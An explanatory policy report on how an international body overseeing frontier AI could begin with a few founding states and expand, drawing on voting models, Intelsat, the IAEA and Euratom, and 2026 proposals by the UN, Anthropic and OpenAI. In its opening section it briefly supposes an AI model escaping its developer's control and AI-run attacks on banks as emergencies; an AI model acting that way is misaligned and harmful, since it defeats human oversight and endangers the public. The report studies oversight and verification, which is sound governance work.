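# Phased Membership for an International AI Oversight Body: Starting with Few States and Expanding

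## What phased membership means and why it is proposed for AI oversight

An international AI oversight body is an organisation through which states would jointly supervise frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Phased membership is one plan for creating it. A few states, the founding coalition, write the first rules and start work, and other states join over time on terms set by those rules. Supporters do not want to wait for every country to agree. Critics fear that the countries with the most advanced AI will not join.

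### What the body would do

The body might set standards, test models, verify that states and companies comply, and call governments together in an emergency. Setting standards is the least demanding of these for everyone involved. The body publishes what a developer should do before releasing a powerful model, such as which dangers to look for and how much risk is too much. To test a model, examiners need access to it so they can try to make it do harmful things, such as break into a computer network, and report how far they got.

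Verification means checking, by inspection, testing or monitoring, that states and companies keep to the rules. This is probably the hardest job technically. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives several reasons. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and the inputs to training have many other uses. A developer that secretly carried on while its rivals paused could take the lead, so the temptation to cheat is enormous. Inspectors can walk through a nuclear enrichment plant, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) pointed out, but outsiders see very little of what goes on inside a data centre.

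An emergency might be a model that has escaped its developer's control, or an AI-run attack on banks in several countries at once. Many governments could do little about either on their own. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, has cited 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The most ambitious proposals extend the emergency role to slowing AI development. According to Anthropic's essay, a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. A treaty could set the triggers in advance, but somebody would still have to judge whether events had met them, which is a good reason to want a standing organisation as well as an agreement.

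Some of these jobs depend on membership much more than others. Ten states can write a good standard that a company in an eleventh can adopt, but they cannot inspect a data centre in the eleventh state without its permission, or slow down a company there.

### How a treaty organisation comes into being

Most organisations of this kind are based on a treaty. Governments negotiate a text and adopt it, usually at a conference. They then sign it, which signals support but does not yet bind them to its main duties. A state accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it, and in many countries the legislature has to approve this first. The treaty normally enters into force, or takes effect, only after a set number of states have ratified it, sometimes including particular named states. It then binds only the states that have ratified it, and the organisation can hold its first assembly, agree a budget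 and hire staff. States that took no part in the negotiation can join later by accession, which usually means accepting the text as it stands. Governments can also issue a political declaration instead of a treaty, which takes effect the day they announce it but is not legally binding.

### Three ways to begin

Governments that want an oversight body could start with all states, with the leading AI powers, or with a small group of willing states.

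The United Nations' approach is to include every country from the start. In Shanghai in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that a "handful of countries or companies" cannot govern AI and that every nation needs a seat at the table, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported. This is mainly an argument about fairness. In remarks carried by allAfrica (2026), Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held that month, had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often get no chance to comment on rules that affect them. She also wants her government to be able to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and to buy them only on that condition.

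Membership could start with the United States and China because companies there develop the most capable models. A deal between the two governments would cover most of the frontier from the start, and other countries could join later. Guterres has also shown some sympathy for this approach. In September 2026 he urged the countries with "the highest capacity in the frontiers of AI" to make contact, exchange information and agree on common guardrails. But in the same remarks, reported in Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*, he called it essential to have "everybody on board" at any future summit. These positions are compatible if the powers talk first and the world meets later, though Guterres did not set out a sequence.

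An oversight body that starts with a small willing group begins with whichever states are ready, which may include one of the two leading AI powers, or neither. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a version with one of them in the *Financial Times* in July 2026. As SiliconANGLE described it, Altman's "US-led international forum" would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. The World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding states signed its agreement in Shanghai the same month, also began with a limited membership.

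A body that the two leading powers founded and later opened to others would technically have phased membership too. The willing-group plan differs because it doesn't require any particular state to join at the start. This makes the plan easier to carry out, but it is also the source of most doubts about it.

### More states or more powers

Phased membership is distinct from a phased mandate, under which an organisation gains powers over time. For example, the body might publish scientific assessments for its first few years, then write standards, then send inspectors. A body would have phased membership and a full mandate if ten states sent inspectors to each other's data centres from the outset and admitted new members each year.

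The UN's work on AI is nearly the opposite, since it is open to every member state but has little power. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, Guterres described a system with three pillars: policy, science and capacity. A 40-member scientific panel supplies evidence and the Dialogue gives governments a place to talk, but neither carries out inspections. If the UN route ever produces real oversight, it will be by adding powers to a forum that already includes everyone.

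Expanding the membership depends on outside states choosing to apply, but expanding the body's powers requires the consent of existing members. Some of them may have joined precisely because the body had little power.

### Why start small, and what could go wrong

The main argument for starting with few states is that they can agree on a text faster, because fewer governments can block it. Under a consensus rule, every negotiating state has a veto. Suppose, as a toy model, that each state is 95% likely to accept a given draft and decides independently. The chance that all *n* states accept is then 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 60% for ten states, about 8% for 50, and roughly one in 17,000 for 190.

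Real governments do not decide independently, and negotiators who meet an objection tend to soften the draft rather than give up. Agreements with many signatories are therefore often weaker. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the hosts held back the final statement for a day to collect more signatures. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reported that 86 countries signed and that the statement contained no concrete commitments to regulate. The United States, which had refused to sign the previous year's statement, signed this one. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the wide endorsement as a measure of how little the statement required. The computer scientist Stuart Russell viewed it more favorably and thought countries could build binding commitments on it. One summit is weak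 evidence, particularly as analysts had expected little from this one, partly because of its broad agenda.

The UN's record on autonomous weapons is better evidence of how quickly it acts. In July 2023 Guterres told the Security Council that the UN should have a legally binding ban on fully automated weapons by 2026, according to CNN's *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI* (2023). In November 2026 he was still urging states at the Council to launch the negotiations, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. Talks in Geneva on the subject had just been extended to 2028. A civilian oversight body might be easier to negotiate because weapons directly affect armies, but a three-year target that ends without negotiations is a poor sign for any plan that needs every state to agree.

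Delay is a bigger problem in AI than in most fields. According to Anthropic's essay, the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If that trend continued through a three-year negotiation, task length would double nine times, increasing by a factor of about 500. By the time delegates agreed on rules, the technology would be very different from what it was when they started.

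The basic worry about starting with few states is that the ones that matter most will stay out. The body could then be set up quickly and run well, yet have no authority over any company that trains a frontier model. Neither leading AI power has been easy to recruit. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, complained at the 2023 Security Council meeting about developed countries that build "exclusive small clubs" to hold back others' technology. It is unclear from these remarks how either government would respond to a specific treaty. Zhang's remark is also more than three years old, and it concerned access to technology, not safety inspections.

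States outside the body could also free-ride, gaining safety from other countries' restraint without accepting any themselves. For frontier AI, this may be worse than ordinary free-riding, because, as Anthropic warned in its essay, a slowdown that merely lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. That danger arises only if the founding coalition has frontier developers to slow down. If it has none, its restraint would have very little effect on frontier development.

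### Who asked for international oversight in 2026

Guterres backed the idea of a new UN body for AI as early as 2023. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which both build frontier models, called within days of each other for the world to be able to slow the development of such models.

Anthropic published its essay on 4 June, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet, but that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and expected to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the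 same. It judged that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. It did not propose an international organisation, so the headline of Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* overstates what it had asked for.

In *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation that helps coordinate leading AI efforts to reduce catastrophic risk (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They presented this as a long-held company belief. One of the organisation's goals, they wrote, should be to let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not discuss which states would belong, how it would make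 decisions or who would check compliance. They also gave no date for creating it, although they believe that by March 2028 AI systems working alongside OpenAI's researchers may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research. Altman's July article filled in some of the design. In another policy text, OpenAI pledged to advocate "compatible international approaches" to deciding when and how development should slow or stop, which is a looser idea than a single organisation.

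Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Semafor noted, which gave them reasons to look responsible. Their chief executives had also been saying, or implying, that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. If that is right, a rule that binds every competitor is in a cautious company's commercial interest, so the calls could be both sincere and self-serving. Pressure also came from employees of rival laboratories, who in late July jointly asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that moment, Fortune (2026) reported.

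The UN's appeal came on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Guterres asked member states to work out, "within the next year", a framework for managing AI risks that takes in the whole world, rests on common principles and has credible, independent oversight behind it, as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported. The framework would include:

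- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put all this into practice

Gill had already said that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation. It would give countries a structure for building their own national safety arrangements, which Guterres wants to be compatible, not identical. This makes the one-year deadline more realistic, because a year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, let alone bring one into force. It also leaves open where the "independent oversight" would get its authority.

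Attention to the subject is high, but commitments are scarcer. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the high-level week of the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described the hosts' closing declaration in Bridgetown as a political appeal with no firm funding, and found no evidence of pledges from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the deadline. Smaller groups have moved sooner. By the time of the summit, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland to control frontier models.

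## How the order of joining affects how strict the rules can be

The states that found an oversight body write rules that suit themselves, and each later member brings its own view of how strict those rules should be. New members with votes can loosen the rules, but how much depends largely on the voting procedure, which the founders set before other states join.

### Depth and breadth

An agreement is deep if its rules require states to change a lot of what they would otherwise do. It is broad if it covers many states and much of the relevant activity. A duty to publish an annual summary of safety tests would be shallow because it would change little. A rule that let foreign inspectors halt a training run would be very deep.

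The usual view is that a broader agreement has to be shallower, because terms weakened to win over a reluctant state apply to every member. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) gives the European Community as a familiar example. Only six countries founded it, partly because others in Western Europe did not want to integrate their economies as far. If those countries had taken part, the Treaty of Rome would presumably have required less of every member.

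Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that a large organisation will tend to achieve deeper cooperation if it starts small than if it starts with many members. Founders who follow this advice would begin with the states that want strict rules and admit others as they become willing to accept those rules.

Depth is harder to measure than a single scale suggests. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, called the supposed dilemma too simple, because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others. An AI body might have very detailed testing standards and no inspectors, or vague standards and inspectors who can go anywhere. Still, a single scale is enough to show how the order of joining affects how strict the rules can be.

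### A worked example with nine states

Suppose nine states are choosing how strict a rule should be, on a scale from 1 to 9. State 1 prefers 1, state 2 prefers 2, and so on. Each state has one vote and supports whichever option is closer to its own number.

If all nine states found the body together and decide by majority, the rule will be 5. Only four states (1 to 4) would support lowering it to 4, and only four (6 to 9) would support raising it to 6. If only states 7, 8 and 9 found the body, the same reasoning gives a rule of 8.

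The other six states now join, and the members vote on loosening the rule one step at a time. States 1 to 7 prefer a rule of 7 to a rule of 8, so the step from 8 to 7 gets seven of the nine votes. The step from 7 to 6 gets six votes, the step from 6 to 5 gets five, and the step from 5 to 4 gets four. If loosening requires a simple majority (five votes), the rule falls to 5. If it requires two thirds (six votes), the rule stops at 6. If it requires three quarters (seven votes, after rounding up), the rule stops at 7.

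Under simple majority voting, the rule ends up exactly where it would have been if all the members had founded the body together. The higher thresholds preserve part of the founders' standard, and a threshold of four fifths, or eight votes, would preserve all of it. Founders who want strict rules should probably negotiate harder over the amendment clause than over most of the rules themselves.

The speed of expansion also affects how strict the rules can be. The table shows the rule at each stage if the body admits one state at a time, taking the strictest outsider first.

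| Members | Simple majority | Two thirds | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 7–9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| States 6–9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| States 5–9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| States 4–9 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| States 3–9 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| States 2–9 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| States 1–9 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

If loosening the rules needs three quarters of the votes, the founders can go from three members to seven without giving up anything. With a simple majority, the rules already become one step looser when the fifth member joins. Founders who foresee this have a reason to stop admitting states at some point, so a membership meant to be temporary could become permanent. A high threshold makes expansion safer for the founders, so it may lead to a broader body.

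This result depends partly on the one-step condition. Suppose loosening needs two thirds and a member proposes going straight from 8 to 5. State 6 prefers 5 to 8 because 5 is closer to its own number, so states 1 to 6 vote in favour and the proposal passes. If the rules could change only one step at a time, the same six states would get no further than 6. A body with a two-thirds rule would also need to control who can put proposals to a vote, and in what form.

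A high voting threshold can also backfire if it applies to tightening the rules. This is a serious problem for AI because a rule can become less strict without any vote to change its wording. Suppose a rule covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, dangerous models fall below the limit, and states that prefer lax rules only have to block an update to keep those models exempt. The founders could set a lower voting threshold for tightening than for loosening, or let a technical committee adjust the computing limit each year.

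A rule's effect across all states matters as well as its strictness. If the rule is a minimum, stricter states keep their own standards, and the effect can be measured by adding up how strict all nine states are in practice. Without a body, the total is 45. A body of states 7, 8 and 9 with a minimum of 8 raises it to just 46, because only state 7 has to change anything. A universal body with a minimum of 5 raises it to 55. Starting with three states and expanding under the three-quarters rule raises it to 66, so in this example nearly all the benefit comes from the states that join later. The sum counts every state equally, which is a poor assumption for frontier AI because most states have no frontier developer to restrain.

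### What the voting model leaves out

State 1 wants a strictness of 1 but, under the three-quarters rule, joins a body that requires 7. The model includes no reason for it to do so. Gilligan made a related criticism of treating treaty-making like a vote in a legislature. A district that loses a vote in a national parliament still has to obey the law, whereas a state that dislikes a treaty can refuse to sign it, or sign it and cheat. Lax states would need some compensation, such as access to a market or a technology, before the voting rules could affect them.

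Alternatively, outsiders might change their minds before they join. This is closer to the sequential argument, because if state 4 wants a rule of 7 by the time it applies, its vote won't weaken the rules. Governments might change their minds after a serious AI accident, or after watching the founders follow strict rules for a few years without much harm to themselves. But founders then can't plan the pace of expansion, because it depends on events in other countries.

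Research on other subjects gives the sequential argument some support. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argued that the trade-off between breadth and depth arises when a group of states first negotiates a trade deal, because a larger group has more varied preferences. They expected it not to arise in follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a mathematical study of agreements on problems such as climate change, found that a coalition can start small and still grow large over time. It contrasted narrow, deep agreements that last with broad, shallow ones that are short-lived. Trade is the easier case because members can keep the benefits to themselves. Climate agreements are closer to AI safety because outsiders can free-ride on them.

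### Gilligan's objection: obligations can differ

In the nine-state example, every member follows the same rule. Gilligan argued that this assumption produces the whole trade-off, and that many real agreements do not fit it. Suppose three countries share a polluted lake, and two want to clean it up while the third doesn't much care. Letting the two keen countries pollute more would not tempt the third, which wants to pollute more itself but doesn't want its neighbours to. It makes more sense to give the keen countries low limits and the reluctant one a high limit that is still below what it emits now. All three are then better off, and the third country has joined without weakening the limits on the other two.

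Gilligan built a bargaining model to show this formally. Each state *i* chooses a level of pollution *x*ᵢ and has a preferred level *z*ᵢ for itself, but would like everyone else to emit nothing. Its utility, or how well it does, is

*U*ᵢ = −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² − Σ *x*ⱼ²

where the sum runs over all the other states. Without a treaty each state simply emits its preferred amount. To negotiate one, chance picks a state to make a proposal, which lists the states it wants to invite and a separate limit for each. If every invited state accepts, the treaty takes effect. If any of them refuses, nothing happens that round and chance picks a proposer again. Once a treaty is in place, the members punish a cheat by going back to their old pollution levels for a while.

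In this model, the proposer offers each state just enough to make it sign and comply. If another state joins and cuts its pollution even slightly, the existing members gain and would accept less generous terms, so the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts. Adding a member never loosens the limits on the states the proposer had already invited, though the proposer's own limit can rise a little.

In Gilligan's numerical example there are five states. Four of them prefer to emit 1 unit and the fifth prefers 2.

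| | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (the proposer) | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |

Leaving out the most reluctant state raises total emissions, because that state keeps emitting 2 units and the other four cut their own emissions by less than they would if it were a member.

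This is a good argument against excluding a state for the sake of depth, but a much weaker one for waiting until everyone agrees. State 5's utility is −4 with no treaty, −0.739 inside the treaty and −0.549 if the other four have a treaty without it, so it would most like to free-ride. It can't do that in the model, because a refusal means that there is no treaty that round, and state 5 has to put up with everyone's old pollution levels in the meantime. A phased body gives up this threat, because the founding coalition goes ahead without the reluctant states, which can then free-ride. Gilligan acknowledged that the unanimity rule is a limitation, since real treaties do not usually have one.

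The historical cases suggest that the trade-off between depth and breadth depends on the kind of rule. Gilligan noted that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the world's market economies at the time, and that nobody kept out protectionist states to preserve its depth. India, one of the most protectionist countries, joined in 1948. When the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals took effect in 1989, its members accounted for 82% of world consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, and they did not all have to meet the same level. Europe's monetary union was different because a currency union has one money supply. Its members argued intensely over depth and breadth, and set strict conditions on deficits and inflation that kept some countries waiting.

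An AI oversight body would have some rules that can vary between members and some that probably can't. Members could easily pay different contributions or take on new duties at different speeds, and a state with no large data centres needs few inspections. But a test that a model must pass before release probably has to be the same everywhere, because a company whose model fails in a strict country could release it from a lax one. An agreed pause has the same problem. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* points out that offering every state the same agreement wastes incentives on states that would have complied anyway, while separate deals multiply the time and effort spent negotiating. A reasonable design would have a short list of common rules, with a high threshold for loosening them, and let the rest vary.

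### Intelsat: a dominant founder gives way

Intelsat, the organisation that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites, deliberately began with few members. The United States had a large technological lead and wanted a quick success in its space race with the Soviet Union. Within a month of passing the August 1962 law that committed it to a global system, the United States had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). American officials feared that the Soviet Union would delay UN talks, and they expected developing countries to demand one vote per state. The Western European governments bargained as a bloc, and the United States insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight. The process took two years.

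The resulting interim agreements opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964 and took effect the same day. Their text, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), lists 19 prospective members and gives each a quota that set both its share of the costs and its votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and the Vatican 0.05%. Comsat, a company that the American law had created, held the American quota and managed the system.

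Any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join later, and more than two dozen other governments signed within the six months allowed. Existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room for newcomers, but the founders protected themselves by capping the newcomers' combined original quotas at 17%. The American share could therefore never fall below about 50.6% (83% of its initial 61%).

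Even so, the United States could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus at least 12.5 points from others. At the founding, Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed the support of at least one European government. For some urgent matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement, which allowed the United States and those three countries to go ahead without Europe.

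In exchange for these terms, the Europeans got a promise to renegotiate. According to Forethought, both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in a few years. Intelsat's committee had to report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, with the aim of having them in force by 1 January 1970. Talks began in February 1969 and took three conferences. The new agreement opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973, three years behind schedule.

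| | Interim agreements | Permanent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | August 1964 | February 1973 |
| Members | 19 listed founders, soon joined by more than two dozen others | More than 60 at the start, with 32 more joining by July 1980 |
| Largest vote | United States, 61% | No more than 40% for any member of the board |
| Major decisions | The largest vote plus 12.5 points | Two thirds of the weighted vote from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
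| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |

The most important change in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) is to the rule for major decisions. A member with 40% of the vote could still stop the others from reaching two thirds. But a proposal could also pass if all but three of the roughly 20 governors supported it, regardless of their share of the weighted vote. The United States therefore now needed three other governors to vote with it to block a proposal. A separate assembly gave every state one vote, though on most matters it could only express views and make recommendations.

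At least one of the founders' original rules became weaker. The interim arrangements did not allow regional satellite systems, and the United States wanted to keep that ban. The permanent agreement still aimed for a single global system, but it let members set up separate systems after hearing the assembly's recommendations. This looks like the loosening we would expect from the nine-state example, although much of the pressure for new terms came from the European founders, and newcomers may not have been decisive.

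Intelsat is fairly weak evidence about strict rules. Its members joined to get telephone and television links, a return on their investment and access to technical information, and none had to give up anything comparable to training a frontier model. It is better evidence that a dominant founder will sometimes give up its privileges. The new agreement could take effect only if two thirds of the interim members consented, including members with two thirds of the quotas. The United States could therefore have blocked the loss of its privileges, but it did not. It had wanted control mainly over early choices, above all the type of satellite, and the members had made those long before 1973.

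### The International Atomic Energy Agency: rivals inside from the start

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, took the opposite route. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged when it began work in 1957, and its statute could take effect only after several of the leading nuclear states had ratified it. Its inspectors had strong powers on paper, including access at all times to all relevant places, data and people, but they could use these powers only on projects that the agency had assisted or where a government had agreed to inspection.

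The agency adopted its first detailed inspection rules in 1961, and these covered only small reactors. The Soviet Union and India had resisted intrusive inspection. The Soviet Union began to support it in about 1963, as both superpowers grew more worried about other countries acquiring nuclear weapons, and during the 1960s the agency extended its rules to large reactors and fuel plants. The biggest step came from outside the agency, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers took on no such duty. This is the kind of unequal obligation Gilligan had in mind, and many other states have resented it ever since.

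Inspectors still concentrated on the material governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. Each state decides whether to accept it.

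So a body that included rival powers from the start did end up with much stricter rules, but it took 40 years. States had to consent again at each stage, and only a change in superpower interests or an alarming discovery persuaded them to. The median state in 1957 did not want strong inspections, and the agency did not get them until enough states had changed their minds.

Euratom, whose treaty took effect in 1958, began with six Western European countries. From the outset, its inspectors had a right of access to civil nuclear material in all six, and every state that later joined the European Communities accepted the same system. This is probably the clearest historical support for starting with few members and strict rules. However, the six were allies that were already merging parts of their economies, and they exempted material for military use. The Soviet Union, the rival that most needed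 reassurance, also would not accept Euratom's inspections of West Germany as sufficient because West Germany's own allies ran them, so the IAEA had to check there as well.

All these bodies date from a period when governments made formal treaties more readily. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies on lessons for AI policy from older institutions, contrasts the treaty-based commitments of the 1940s with today's mix of formal and informal organisations that cooperate and compete. An AI body might find it harder than Euratom did to bind even six states to strict rules.

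### What founders' privileges protect and what they cost

Founders can also protect their standard by keeping rights that later members do not get, such as extra votes, a veto, permanent seats or control of the staff. In the nine-state example, suppose any loosening needs the consent of two of the three founders. States 8 and 9 would refuse to loosen the rule from 8 to 7, so it would stay at 8 however many states joined. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal modelled on Intelsat, similarly requires major decisions to have the support of two thirds of the founding members as well as two thirds of the votes.

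Privileges like these can make a deep agreement possible. A government that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres will want to know that a wave of new members cannot change what the inspectors look for or who sees their findings. Privileges also protect early decisions that are hard to reverse. The United States used its position at Intelsat to get satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simple ground stations. The telephone company AT&T had been developing lower satellites, which needed much more expensive stations and would mostly have served traffic between rich countries. American dominance here helped the poorer countries that joined later, although Washington's motive was influence over them.

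But a founders' veto protects the standard only while the founders support it. If states 8 and 9 elected governments that wanted a strictness of 3, the veto would no longer protect the standard, and if it also applied to tightening, it could stop newer members from restoring the standard. Governments change position quickly on AI, as the United States did over the two summit statements.

Privileges also cause resentment, especially when they have no end date. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have kept their vetoes since 1945, while the organisation has grown from 51 states to 193, and no amendment to the UN Charter can remove a veto without its holder's consent. At Intelsat, small countries pressed for more than a token share, and from 1966 the committee admitted them with a minimum share of 0.05% whatever their use of the system, which gave them the same weight as the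 Vatican. For an AI body, the greater danger is that a privilege offends a state it badly needs. China's complaint about "exclusive small clubs" was partly about this kind of arrangement. If a group of middle powers founded the body and kept a veto, the United States and China would both have to join as junior members, and it is hard to imagine either agreeing.

Founders could limit the damage by tying privileges to a criterion that newcomers can meet. The IAEA's statute reserves board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, without naming them. An AI body could do the same for states that host frontier developers or accept the most inspections. Rewarding inspections would be better for safety, since it would give power to the states that accept the strictest checks.

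The founders could also give their privileges a binding expiry date. Intelsat's interim agreement set 1970 only as a target for its replacement and stayed in force until the replacement took effect, so every month of delay prolonged the American majority. A stronger clause would state what happens if the talks fail, for example that the founders' extra votes lapse after six years even without agreement on new terms. Founders who wanted to keep some influence would then have a reason to finish the negotiations on time.

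## Which states would have to be founders

An oversight body can apply its rules only where its members have authority, so its founders largely determine what it can do at first. The main candidates are the United States with its allies, the United States and China, middle powers, the G20, and states together with companies. Middle powers are states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, such as Canada, Germany or Singapore.

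### Allies and the chip supply chain

Forethought's proposal for an international project to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do) suggests nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which make essential equipment, materials or components for advanced chips. Other states could join later without founders' rights. The project would build AI as well as control it, but the same nine states could found a body that only oversaw AI.

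The nine have practical advantages. They are few, and most already share military secrets with the United States, which would make it easier for them to let each other's inspectors see sensitive work. The chip countries also give the group some control over who can build a large data centre.

Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI*, builds on the same supply chain but divides the work among four institutions:

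- national rules that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power
- an international agency that harmonises and monitors those national rules
- an agreement that stops states without certified rules from importing advanced chips
- a joint project in which the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs

Under Belfield's division, the joint project and the monitoring agency need not have the same founders. The joint project needs partners who trust each other with their most valuable technology. The monitoring agency could admit any state willing to be monitored, and it would do more good if rivals joined. A single body with one list of founders would have to compromise between these needs.

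The strongest objection to an allied group is that it leaves out China, whose developers the members would most want to check. Beijing could reasonably see a body of nine allies who control the chip supply as an attempt to hold China back, and respond by speeding up. Members would then hesitate to slow their own companies. An allied body might therefore inspect its members well but give them little reason to slow down.

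The allies also disagree about chips. A new American measure to curb China's access to them is meeting opposition in the Netherlands, home of the equipment maker ASML, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). If the founders wanted to include chip controls in the treaty, they would have to settle that disagreement first or leave it to later votes.

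### The problem of Taiwan

Forethought's roster of nine states leaves out Taiwan because including it could provoke China. Yet Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produces nearly all of the world's most advanced AI processors, including those that the American company Nvidia designs. TSMC has begun production in Arizona, but most of its advanced capacity is still in Taiwan.

Treaties usually let only states join, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as one. China regards the island as part of its territory. Xi Jinping raised Taiwan with Donald Trump when they met on 19 November 2026, and China's foreign ministry afterwards warned Washington to act properly on the issue to avoid serious turbulence, as RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) reported. Admitting Taiwan as a founding state would probably end any chance of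 admitting China later.

Other organisations have admitted Taiwan without calling it a state. The World Trade Organization lets customs territories join as well as states, so Taiwan entered in January 2002, the month after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". Ministers had approved the two applications on consecutive days, so neither side could use its own membership to block the other. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum calls its members "economies" and lists Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei".

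The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a precedent for inspection without membership. It stopped recognising Taiwan's government in 1971, but has continued to inspect the island's nuclear plants under an agreement that also involves the United States. An AI body could inspect chip factories there under a similar arrangement. It could also ask TSMC's customers for their order records, although inspectors would learn less from these than from visiting the factory.

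The founders would need to deal with this in the original treaty. If the treaty admits only states and China later joins, China could block any amendment that needed its consent. At the start, the founders could with little difficulty include a clause that admits "economies" or allows inspection agreements with non-members.

### The United States and China first

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump wrote before the Washington summit in September that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control.

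At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to establish a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", in which their governments would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that Xi had agreed to the term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel.

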